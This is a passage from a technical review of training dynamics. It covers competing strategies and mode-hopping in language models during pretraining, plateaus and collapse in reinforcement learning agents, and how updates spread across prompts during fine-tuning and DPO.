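| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

In two further seeds, Li and Sreedhar used activation patching to trace the loss of the end-of-sentence skill to the first three layers. They also found one critical head in each seed, but it differed between seeds. Some of these heads had opposite effects on different tests at the end of training, which suggests that they had taken on a new role, as in the two-layer transformer, and had not simply deteriorated. The patching result was statistically weak in one of the two seeds, and Li and Sreedhar describe their findings as a source of hypotheses. However, the skill collapsed in every seed, which is unlikely to be chance.

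A strategy that appears early may also hinder others. Early in training, BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, develops attention heads that link grammatically related words. Researchers have delayed these heads by penalizing attention between such words, then removing the penalty later. A brief delay gave the best accuracy on most grammar tests, but a delay that lasted until the model had found an alternative strategy gave the worst accuracy on nearly all of them. The brief delay did not noticeably improve results on most broader tests of language understanding. The penalty may also have affected more than the targeted heads, so the results don't prove that those heads had hindered other strategies.

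### Mode-hopping in large language models

In the small models, each strategy usually rose and fell once. Wen and colleagues found more erratic changes in Olmo 3 and in Apertus, another family of open language models. They built tests in which a shallow pattern and the actual task lead to different answers, then compared the probabilities each checkpoint assigned to those answers.

| Test | Example | Shallow answer | Answer the task calls for |
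|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | 68 − 60, after problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Repeated answers | Solve −25 = −41 + a, after problems with the answer 83 | 83 | 16 |
| Flipped labels | A positive review, after reviews with reversed labels | Positive | Negative |
| Intuitive answers | The price of a ball, if a bat and ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more | $0.10 | $0.05 |
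| Surprising facts | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |

The test of successive answers is the "answer+1" test on which the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 briefly dropped from 81% to 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens. The table shows a shortened example. Each full prompt had 32 solved problems, such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. Their answers ran from 1 to 32, so the shallow answer to the next problem was 33. Wen and colleagues used 494 test problems and averaged the results over four selections of solved problems. A score of 0% therefore means the checkpoint preferred 33 almost every time, even though checkpoints 20 billion tokens earlier and later usually did the subtraction.

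The flipped-label test resembles the label swap in the two-layer transformer. Each prompt contained 24 to 100 texts with their labels reversed, and the model had to follow the reversed labels instead of what it had learned about words like "great". What counts as a mistake is more debatable here than in arithmetic, because a model that calls a positive review positive ignores the prompt but describes the review correctly.

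For the intuitive-answer test, Wen and colleagues took three well-known puzzles and made 200 versions of each with different numbers and objects. The test included no examples to imitate. The shallow answer came from an intuitive shortcut, such as subtracting $1 from $1.10 in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

### What changes with scale

The larger models usually did better, but they were not always more stable. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 mostly stuck to the intuitive answer on the bat-and-ball puzzle and one other puzzle, while the 32-billion-parameter model switched back and forth, mainly after a lot of training. On one repeated-answer test that involved counting letters, the smaller model stayed near 0% throughout. On long film reviews with flipped labels, small models consistently kept to the labels they had memorized, while large ones often followed the prompt.

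A model that is stuck on the shallow answer can't switch between strategies, so more switching may be a sign of progress. Larger models also require more computation per training token. When Wen and colleagues compared models at the same total computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

The effect of scale seems to conflict with the result for Markov chains, where a wider model generalized less easily. The tasks may explain the difference. The wider model could lower its loss by memorizing a small set of chains that covered all its training data. There are far too many arithmetic problems and film reviews for a language model to do the same.

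Wen and colleagues gave models about 90 to 100 facts about a historical figure without naming the person, then asked questions that required identifying them. For one figure, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave the right name about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, while its accuracy on indirect questions swung between 20% and 95%. This is one of the most dramatic results, but it needs some caution. There were only five test questions per figure, each asked 200 times, so a change on one question could move the score a lot.

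### Testing the rival explanations

Wen and colleagues tried to rule out several simpler causes.

The models' accuracy was stable on ten standard datasets, including sentiment classification with the correct labels, which rules out a general loss of ability. It doesn't rule out random fluctuation, because the shallow and general strategies usually give the same answer on ordinary tests, so a shift between them wouldn't show. The special tests that put the two strategies in conflict may be much more sensitive to small changes.

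The reversals also appear in the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shallow one, so pass/fail scoring alone doesn't explain them. But this measure can also make a steady change look abrupt. If the two answers share all the probability and their logit difference moves steadily from 3 to −3, the measure falls from about 0.9 to −0.9, and just over half of that fall happens in the middle third of the range, between 1 and −1. Plotting the logit difference would be a stricter test.

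Large training steps can make a network jump between neighboring solutions. To test whether this caused the reversals, the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step on random training data. Its answers barely changed, even at a high learning rate. This rules out sudden jumps but not a gradual drift over many steps, because the checkpoints on either side of a reversal are 20 billion tokens apart.

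If a model's parameters are only fluctuating around a good solution, averaging them across several checkpoints should bring the model closer to that solution. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints made the reversals smaller but did not remove them, so some of the movement may be ordinary fluctuation.

The models had also trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of data usually considered optimal for their size, so they were not undertrained. Together, these checks make it unlikely that mode-hopping is just a measurement error, but they provide less evidence about its cause.

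### Can training data control the switching?

Wen and colleagues returned to the "answer+1" results to test whether training data matter. They found stretches of the original training run after which the 32-billion-parameter model had moved toward the shallow pattern or toward doing the arithmetic. They then continued training one of the model's intermediate checkpoints on data from the first kind of stretch, data from the second kind, or a random sample.

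The model kept switching when trained on random data, but its behavior settled in the intended direction with either selected set. This is the best evidence that the data affect which answer a model tends to give, but the experiment, which Wen and colleagues call preliminary, used only one checkpoint and one test. They also used that test to select the data, so the result doesn't show that the selected data would help the model generalize on other tasks.

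It is puzzling that the data has this large an effect, because the training text was in random order and any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should have nearly the same mix of topics and styles. Either a few unusual documents have a large effect, or the two answers are so closely balanced that slight differences in the data can switch the model from one to the other. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

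### The capacity-competition account

Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data influence which of them controls the output. This is plausible, since strategies in the two-layer transformer competed in a somewhat similar way. *Training dynamics underlying language model scaling laws* also attributes an early slowdown in language models' progress to "zero-sum learning", in which improvements on some examples worsen performance on others, and reports that larger models are less affected.

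But nobody has yet found the competing circuits in Olmo 3 or Apertus. The wording of the claim has also become more cautious. In a blog post in May 2026, Wen and colleagues described the modes as different algorithms run by different circuits, and wrote that the data in each stretch of training "decides" which circuits win. The abstract of their September paper leaves out the description of the modes and says that the data "may decide". (The paper's introduction still makes the stronger claim.)

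A model's scores on different tests don't consistently rise and fall together, as they should if it switched between a single shallow mode and a single general one. On flipped labels, the correlation between two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic classification it was close to zero. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same dataset were strongly correlated. Wen and colleagues suggest that each dataset has its own cues that lead to shallow answers, and that long reviews, for instance, contain more emotional words. If so, strategies compete in many small contests at once, and "mode" is a misleading word for the outcomes. The correlations were higher in larger models, so larger models may switch more uniformly across tests.

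The results also give little support to the idea that simpler solutions generalize better. Wen and colleagues compared generalization with several measures of complexity, using the best layer for each measure. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers treated the same way gave 0.4. In the May post, they say they have become more skeptical of any simple story about how models learn to generalize. The results don't refute the trade-off that Carroll and colleagues propose, because the local learning coefficient was not one of the measures.

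The mode-hopping study seems to have no independent replications or published critiques so far. The Apertus results partly replicate it, since another team trained those models on different data, but the same researchers ran the same tests. An earlier paper, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, reports related evidence. The loss on individual tokens rose and fell suddenly, even though the average loss fell smoothly and the data were in random order. Many of these jumps were similar across separate training runs.

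A second run of Olmo 3 could test the data explanation in a similar way. If accuracy dipped at the same point with the training text in a different order, the text in that stretch could not be the cause. This would be very expensive at 32 billion parameters, but researchers could look for the circuits in existing checkpoints. They could copy layers or heads between the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens and see which restore the correct answers. They could also use the technique in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which tracks individual features from one checkpoint to the next. If the features behind the arithmetic were still present at 2.19 trillion tokens, the model would still have the skill but have stopped using it on these prompts.

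## Reinforcement learning agents that take one action everywhere

A reinforcement learning agent helps to produce its own training data, whereas in most of the examples so far the data stayed the same whatever the network produced. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and learns from the rewards that follow. It gets no feedback on the actions it didn't take. An agent that takes one action everywhere therefore collects hardly any evidence that another action would sometimes be better, so it can keep overapplying its usual action for a long time.

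### Two contexts and a shared bias

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) reduced this problem to two equally common situations, called contexts, and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, and action 2 earns a reward of 1 in context 2. The wrong action earns nothing.

Let $J_1$ be the probability that the agent takes the right action in context 1, and $J_2$ the same for context 2. The policy has three adjustable numbers:

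$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + b), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ each affect only one context. The bias $b$ is a general preference for action 1, so it helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2.

Training changes the three numbers in the direction that raises $J_1 + J_2$. The slope of $\sigma$ is $g_1 = J_1(1-J_1)$ in the first context and $g_2 = J_2(1-J_2)$ in the second. So $\theta_1$ grows at rate $g_1$, $\theta_2$ at rate $g_2$, and $b$ changes at rate $g_1 - g_2$, because the two contexts pull it in opposite directions. The sum $\theta_1 + b$ then changes at $2g_1 - g_2$. Multiplying by the slope gives

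$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1(2g_1 - g_2), \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = g_2(2g_2 - g_1)$$

Suppose the agent starts with $J_1 = 0.05$ and $J_2 = 0.5$, so it already leans toward action 2. Then $g_1 = 0.0475$ and $g_2 = 0.25$. $J_1$ changes at a rate of about −0.007 and $J_2$ at about +0.113. The agent's total reward rises because it gets better in context 2, but it gets worse in context 1. This happens because the two contexts share a bias, so learning to take action 2 in context 2 also makes action 2 more likely in context 1.

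Following the equations from this starting point gives roughly these values.

| Time | $J_1$ | $J_2$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 70 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

From about time 10 to time 40, the agent is close to the point $(J_1, J_2) = (0, 1)$. At that point, $J_1 = 0$ means the agent always takes action 2 in context 1, and $J_2 = 1$ means it always takes action 2 in context 2. This policy earns half the possible reward.

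Both rates are zero at exactly (0, 1), but this point is a saddle, so an agent near it eventually moves away. How long this takes depends on how far $J_1$ has fallen. At the slowest moment on the plateau, total reward grows at a rate of about $2J_1^2$, so an agent whose success rate in context 1 is ten times lower improves about a hundred times more slowly. In the table, total reward grows about 90 times more slowly at that moment than at the start.

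Many runs do worse than this. If both skills start near zero and every ratio between them is equally likely, one skill gets worse at first in about 59% of cases. In simulations that started with low rewards, Schaul and colleagues found that 20% of runs reached a plateau where reward grew at a rate of 0.00001 or less, over a hundred times slower than the slowest point in the table.

### Interference and on-policy data

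The plateau requires two conditions. One is interference, which in this example comes from the shared bias. If the contexts shared no parameters, $J_1$ would never fall, and it would rise from 0.05 to 0.90 in about 38 units of time instead of 70.

The other ingredient is on-policy data, which is data generated by the current policy. The agent learns about context 1 only when it takes action 1 there, which it does with probability $J_1$. Each time, the reward changes the policy by an amount proportional to $1 - J_1$. Multiplying the two gives $J_1(1-J_1)$, the slope in the equations above. This product is close to zero when the agent almost never takes the right action, so the agent gets almost no signal to take it more often.

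Supervised training provides the correct action with every example, so the factor $J_1$ disappears and the signal is proportional to $1 - J_1$. At $J_1 = 0.05$, the signal is 20 times as strong. From the same starting point, $J_1$ now changes at +0.067 and $J_2$ at +0.013, so the weaker skill improves faster. The shared bias interferes as much as before, but there is no saddle or plateau. The same is true if the agent chooses its actions at random during training.

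The loss in context 1 resembles the minority initial drop in image classifiers, but here the two contexts are equally common and the imbalance comes from the agent's own behavior.

The supervised version of the example has only a single layer, so its gradient depends only on how wrong the answers are. This is consistent with the long plateaus in deep supervised networks, where a mode that is still weak gets a weak signal because the layers multiply, as in the growth equation for linear networks. On-policy data have the same effect in the two-context example. Schaul and colleagues point out this similarity, but they call their explanation of it speculative and aren't sure that learning one mode undoes progress on another.

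### More contexts and possible remedies

With eight contexts and eight actions, the agent typically learned about three contexts before the first plateau. After that it usually learned one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. One possible reason is that success rates on the last contexts have been falling throughout training, so they are far lower than at the start. Deeper or wider policy networks didn't change the general pattern.

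An agent that picks at random 10% of the time will still try the right action about 5% of the time, even when its policy would never choose it. This is enough to remove the saddle point. Developers can also train a separate network for each context and combine the networks later, but they often don't know what the contexts are. Schaul and colleagues suggest that a single game such as Ms. Pac-Man may contain several competing skills, like collecting pellets and avoiding ghosts, but they didn't test this. They also stress that many complex agents show no visible plateaus.

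### An agent that heads for the corner

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed a deep network through a sequence of policies in a simple gridworld. A mouse moves up, down, left or right in an open square of 11 by 11 cells, and the episode ends when it reaches a piece of cheese. The reward is smaller the longer this takes. In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. (One figure caption puts the corner share at about a third, but the stated settings imply 40%.)

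Three policies usually followed one another:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
2. The mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and goes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese.

The first policy ignores the input. It is a fixed mix of two actions, much like the constant solution in a classifier. It eventually reaches the corner from any cell, but it wastes moves against the walls. The second policy uses the input, but it applies one rule, "go to the corner", to cases that need a different one. It always succeeds when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is in a random cell, it succeeds only if the mouse can reach the cheese by moving only up, left, or both, which is true for about 29% of the possible positions.

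### Regret and complexity

Regret is the average reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's current policy. The gridworld has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly.

To explain the stages, they used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior, as they do in neural networks. Carroll and colleagues used the same theory for transformers that first generalize and later memorize. Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret. After $n$ episodes, an idealized Bayesian learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

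$$n\,G + \lambda \ln n$$

where $G$ is the policy's regret and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient.

This measure of complexity, $\lambda$, describes how precisely the parameters have to be set to get a given performance. Near a solution, the fraction of parameter settings whose regret is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the solution's regret is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Halving the margin therefore leaves about a quarter of those settings if $\lambda$ is 2, and about one in a thousand if $\lambda$ is 10.

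As with the transformers, a simple solution can win early and lose later. Suppose the second policy has a coefficient 98 higher than the first, which is about what the researchers measured. If it also lowers regret by 0.1, the learner switches after about 9,000 episodes. If it lowers regret by only 0.01, the switch takes more than 110,000. (These regret differences are invented.)

### What the measurements showed

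In 25 training runs with different random seeds, regret fell sharply at each change of policy while the estimated coefficient rose sharply.

| Policy | Average coefficient | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| To the corner | 126 | 47 |
| To the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The coefficient and regret measure different things. Statistical tests ruled out a linear relationship between them. The coefficient also fell slowly during the second half of the last stage, although the policy barely changed, which suggests that the network found a simpler way to produce the same behavior. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, even when the policy changed.

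This table understates how much the stages varied between settings, because the researchers chose the settings for these runs to get as many runs as possible with both transitions. They also trained 14 or 15 networks at each of 12 combinations of settings. The first policy always appeared early. The second appeared later when the reward depended less on speed, and in some settings it never appeared, so the agent went directly from the random mix to heading for the cheese. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since the first policy's wasted moves reduce the reward only slightly when speed hardly matters. But a smaller difference in reward also means a smaller gradient, so the result isn't strong evidence for this theory in particular.

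The last stage occurs only if the levels vary somewhat. An agent trained with the cheese always in the corner keeps going to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere during training, the corner has no special value and the agent skips the intermediate policies.

Elliott and colleagues say that the link between their Bayesian theory and training by gradient descent is an open problem. Their theorem also assumes that no episode can, by luck, have a better result than the best policy's average from the same starting position. This is true in the gridworld, where the outcome of a move is never random, but not in most environments with chance events. For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition that researchers must check case by case.

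On-policy data could also explain why the corner policy lasts so long. An agent that only moves up and left never reaches cheese below it or to its right. Those episodes earn no reward, so with the training method used here, they contribute nothing to the gradient. The agent has to find the cheese by chance, by moving down or right, which it almost never does. The experiments used only on-policy training, so they can't separate this effect from a preference for simple policies. Training the same network on episodes with many random moves would help separate the two. If the corner stage became much shorter, the lack of useful data would probably explain much of its usual length.

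### Committing to an action too early

The agent in the two-context example always escapes in the end, but some agents don't. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. Training programs usually subtract a number called a baseline from each reward, so that results below the baseline make an action less likely. With a baseline of −1, even the action with a reward of 0 gets a result of 0 − (−1) = +1, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely.

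An agent that happens to try the worse action a few times can become so likely to repeat it that it never tries the better one. In sets of 100 runs, 5%, 14% or 22% ended with the worse action, depending on the size of the training steps, and runs with the largest steps failed most often. Chung and colleagues proved that the agent can get stuck forever, and that making it keep trying every action often enough prevents this.

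The problem isn't limited to odd baselines like −1. With three actions, a baseline chosen to minimize noise in the gradient could also make the agent commit permanently to the second-best action, while a noisier baseline always led it to the best one. These proofs apply to a fast variant called natural policy gradient. For the ordinary method with two actions, the researchers proved a more favorable result.

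Agents can also learn a good policy and then lose it. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in a series of auctions. Every bid above 5 won and every bid below it lost, but higher bids cost more, so the best bid was just above 5. Agents started with bids of around 10 and learned to bid less, but an update that was slightly too large could push nearly all their bids below 5. They then lost every auction and earned nothing, which left them with no rewards to compare and little to learn from.

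In one set of runs, all three agents improved considerably, then dropped to almost zero reward and stayed there until training ended. Limiting the size of each update kept the simplest type of agent at a high reward in every run, but it didn't always work for agents that also used a second network to estimate future rewards. Near one collapse, that network's estimates were so wrong that losing bids were rated higher than winning ones.

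An agent that bids too low in every auction looks like the one-action policy on Schaul and colleagues' plateau, and the two couldn't be distinguished from a single checkpoint. They differ in how often the agent still tries something else. On the plateau, at $J_1 = 0.02$, the agent takes the right action in context 1 once in 50 attempts. In a full collapse, it may not take the right action again during training.

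### Primacy bias

An agent can also fail to improve even when it has all the data it needs. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, then continued with normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after collecting nearly a million new data points.

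In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent with nine updates per action, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with random parameters, which quickly learned to run well. So the first agent had collected enough useful experience but could no longer learn from it. This is nearly the reverse of the two-context example, where the network could learn the second action immediately if it saw enough examples of it.

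As a remedy based on this result, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the network, or sometimes the whole network, while keeping the stored experience. This raised a standard summary score on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48, and scores on two sets of simulated control tasks rose by about a third. Resets made little difference on tasks that the agents already learned reliably.

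The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have since moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and toward causes they can measure directly, such as units that have stopped responding, growing parameters, and internal vectors that use fewer directions. Larger networks may suffer less. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that unhelpful early data substantially harmed later learning in small models but did almost no harm in sufficiently large ones. That study was about pretraining, where the data don't depend on the model's behavior, so it doesn't show that large reinforcement learning agents are safe from the problem.

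Primacy bias can make a crude early policy last when it would otherwise be temporary. An agent damaged by this bias doesn't necessarily take one action everywhere.

### Tests in language models

The largest agents that researchers have tested for these effects are language models trained with rewards for correct answers. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested for ray interference in a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They collected mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so when every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from.

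The researchers then added an equal number of easier problems, hoping that skills learned on them would carry over. At first the model made faster progress on the hard problems, but it soon leveled off and solved fewer of them than a model trained on the hard problems alone.

A smaller experiment used one easy and one hard problem, and plotted success on one against success on the other, as in the two-context example. When the problems were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy one while progress on the hard one stalled. A closely related easy problem did less harm. This is good evidence that the pattern can occur in a much larger network, although the researchers inferred interference from the scores and did not trace it to particular shared parameters. Including the first part of a human solution in some copies of the hard problems worked better than adding easy problems, and the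 model also improved on the versions without these hints.

Training on some easier problems can help a model learn a harder task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a task in which a model had to find its way through a network with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never succeeded with standard training, but it learned the full task after the researchers mixed in examples with five branches of five nodes. Examples with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, didn't help. A strategy that works with two branches may fail with ten, where the model has to explore many more alternatives.

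Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, extend the idea of primacy bias to pretraining, which makes up most of a language model's early experience. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained them further with rewards for correct answers. The more uneven the mix of digits in the first stage, the longer the classifiers took to learn the rare digits in the second. The range of images they could get right in several attempts also shrank, which didn't happen in networks that started the second stage with random parameters.

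Nguyen and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in a language model with 3 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 68.8% of a set of olympiad problems at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems lowered this to 66.4%, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9%. These differences are small, and the benefit didn't last. When they trained on the hard problems for four times as long, the model continued to solve more problems it couldn't solve before, but it forgot so many easier ones that its overall score fell. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that learning some problems can make a model worse at others, and that training concentrates on problems the model can already solve.

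## Answers and formats that spread during fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers to prompts, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from a score for each one. Either method can make an answer or a format spread to prompts that call for something else. Fine-tuning can also amplify strong preferences that the model already has from pretraining.

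### How one update reaches other prompts

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyzed how a single training step on one example changes a model's predictions for another. The easiest case to follow is one where only the output layer changes. Let $h(x)$ be the model's internal vector for prompt $x$. The logit of token $y$ is the dot product of that vector with the token's own list of weights. A step with learning rate $\eta$ that teaches the model to answer prompt $x_u$ with $y$ changes the logit of $y$ at another prompt $x_o$ by

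$$\Delta z_y(x_o) = \eta\,\big(1 - p_y(x_u)\big)\; h(x_u)\cdot h(x_o)$$

where $p_y(x_u)$ is the probability the model already gave $y$ at the trained prompt. The right answer at $x_o$ isn't in the formula at all, so the logit rises wherever the two vectors overlap. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. A step that raises the logit by 5 at the trained prompt raises it by 3 at the other one. If the token's probability there was 0.01% and the other logits hardly move, it grows to about 0.2%. In a full network, where every layer changes, the overlap between the two prompts' gradients plays the same part.

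Ren and Sutherland saw this first with handwritten digits, where training on a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4. They then fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to several kinds of answer for 500 of those prompts.

| Answer to a given prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
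|---|---|
| The trained answer | rose throughout |
| A rephrasing of the trained answer | rose slightly, then fell |
| The trained answer to a different prompt | rose throughout, but more slowly |
| Random words | fell throughout |

The rephrasings became more likely at first because they resemble the trained answers. But probabilities must add up to one, so raising one answer also pushes all the others down. As the model learned the trained answers, its errors shrank, and so did the indirect boost to the rephrasings. The downward push then outweighed the boost, and the rephrasings became less likely again.

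The probability of answers to other prompts kept rising, since the model was also training on those answers directly. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains a type of hallucination in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. That is plausible for fragments, but the average log-probability of these complete answers stayed below −100, so the model would almost never have written one out in full.

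### A new fact that leaks into other answers

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured leaks from single texts. They used a language model to write 1,320 texts, ranging from plain facts to shuffled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colors, places, jobs or foods. One text made false claims about hurricanes and linked joy to the color vermilion.

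The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text, adding it to 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples. After learning the hurricane text, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word for sand and human skin. To measure this effect, which they call priming, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged the result over prompts on the same theme:

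$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{test prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{test prompt})}$$

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training. Priming usually followed when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little above that. The pattern held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama) and among the 110 texts that contained the same keyword. Those texts had the same test prompts, so differences in the starting probabilities at those prompts can't explain the pattern among them.

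The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, one every 20 batches. The leak was much weaker across themes, for example from a color to prompts about jobs. The leak also depended much less on surprise when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

The formula above doesn't explain the threshold. Its error term, $1 - p$, is 0.9 for a keyword with a probability of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for one with a probability of 0.00001, so the first step is almost equally strong for both. The total distance each keyword's logit has to rise is a better candidate. To reach a probability of 0.9, the first keyword's logit has to rise by about 4.4 relative to the others, and the second's by about 13.7. If this were the whole explanation, priming should increase as the model memorizes the text. Sun and colleagues found that it did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or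 Gemma, and they say they still don't understand the mechanism.

One of the two remedies they tested rewrites a text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the keyword and make it less surprising. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence that surprise causes priming and doesn't just predict it.

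The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the parameter changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, it cut median priming by 96% and left memorization largely intact. When the researchers instead kept only the largest 15%, the model still learned the fact and still showed priming. Priming therefore seems to depend on a small set of large changes that the model doesn't need in order to learn the fact.

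Sun and colleagues tested their models after the insertions had ended. Further training on ordinary text might well remove the leak, but these results don't show whether it does.

### Pushing an answer down and raising the wrong one

Some fine-tuning also teaches a model what not to write. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses prompts that each come with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Its loss is

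$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before DPO, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the two-context example. Only the gap between the two answers matters. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the gap can improve while both answers become less likely.

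In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the preferred answer lost probability, and so did almost every other answer they tracked. They explain where the probability went with what they call the squeezing effect. In a softmax, a step of strength $\eta$ against an answer with probability $p_-$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1-p_-)$ and raises the logit of every other answer $j$ by $\eta p_j$. Of these, the most probable answer therefore gets the largest increase. In the invented example below, $\eta = 2$ and B is the answer that the developers want.

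| Answer | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 37% |
| C | 9% | 3% | 13% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1% |

D had only one percentage point to lose, yet A gained 17, mostly from B. Pushing down A, which was already likely, raises B instead. (DPO also pushes B up directly, which the example leaves out.) The problem occurs when training rejects answers that the model would hardly ever give, which is common when the answer pairs come from people or another model.

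Ren and Sutherland tracked the most probable token at each position during DPO, a form of preference training. The total log-probability of these tokens per answer rose, on average, from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than that of the trained answers had risen in supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that this concentration of probability on the likeliest tokens could also explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training. The concentration showed no sign of fading, and running DPO for longer makes the desired answers even less likely.

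*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows a second way for a preferred answer to become less likely. Its probability tends to fall more when its internal vectors resemble those of the rejected answer. This is the reverse of the leak described at the start of this section, because training against one answer also makes similar answers less likely.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to run supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down answers that were already improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with the standard method, winning about 47% of comparisons against it. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six, it won 67% and 54%, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the judge. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead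 weakens the downward push on a rejected answer once that answer is very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis to reinforcement learning, with a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

### Longer answers first, better answers later

A model can pick up the form of good reasoning before it can reason well. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 mathematics problems. The example solutions were long, with false starts, backtracking and checks, and all had correct final answers. Training lasted eight passes through the data, each taking 80 steps. The reported results are averages over three random seeds.

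| Step | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding | Following instructions | Tokens per instruction-following answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 3,700 |
| 10 | 79.3% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 4,300 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 28,300 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 14,000 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 8,900 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 3,800 |

At step 20, the model gave long, exploratory answers even to simple instructions about wording or layout. Answers averaged 28,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many probably reached the limit before they were finished. The coding answers were longest at step 40, when accuracy had already returned to its starting level, so length is only a rough guide to the model's progress. Accuracy on a harder mathematics contest rose from 14.7% at the start to 24.3% at step 20, so the dip did not occur on every test.

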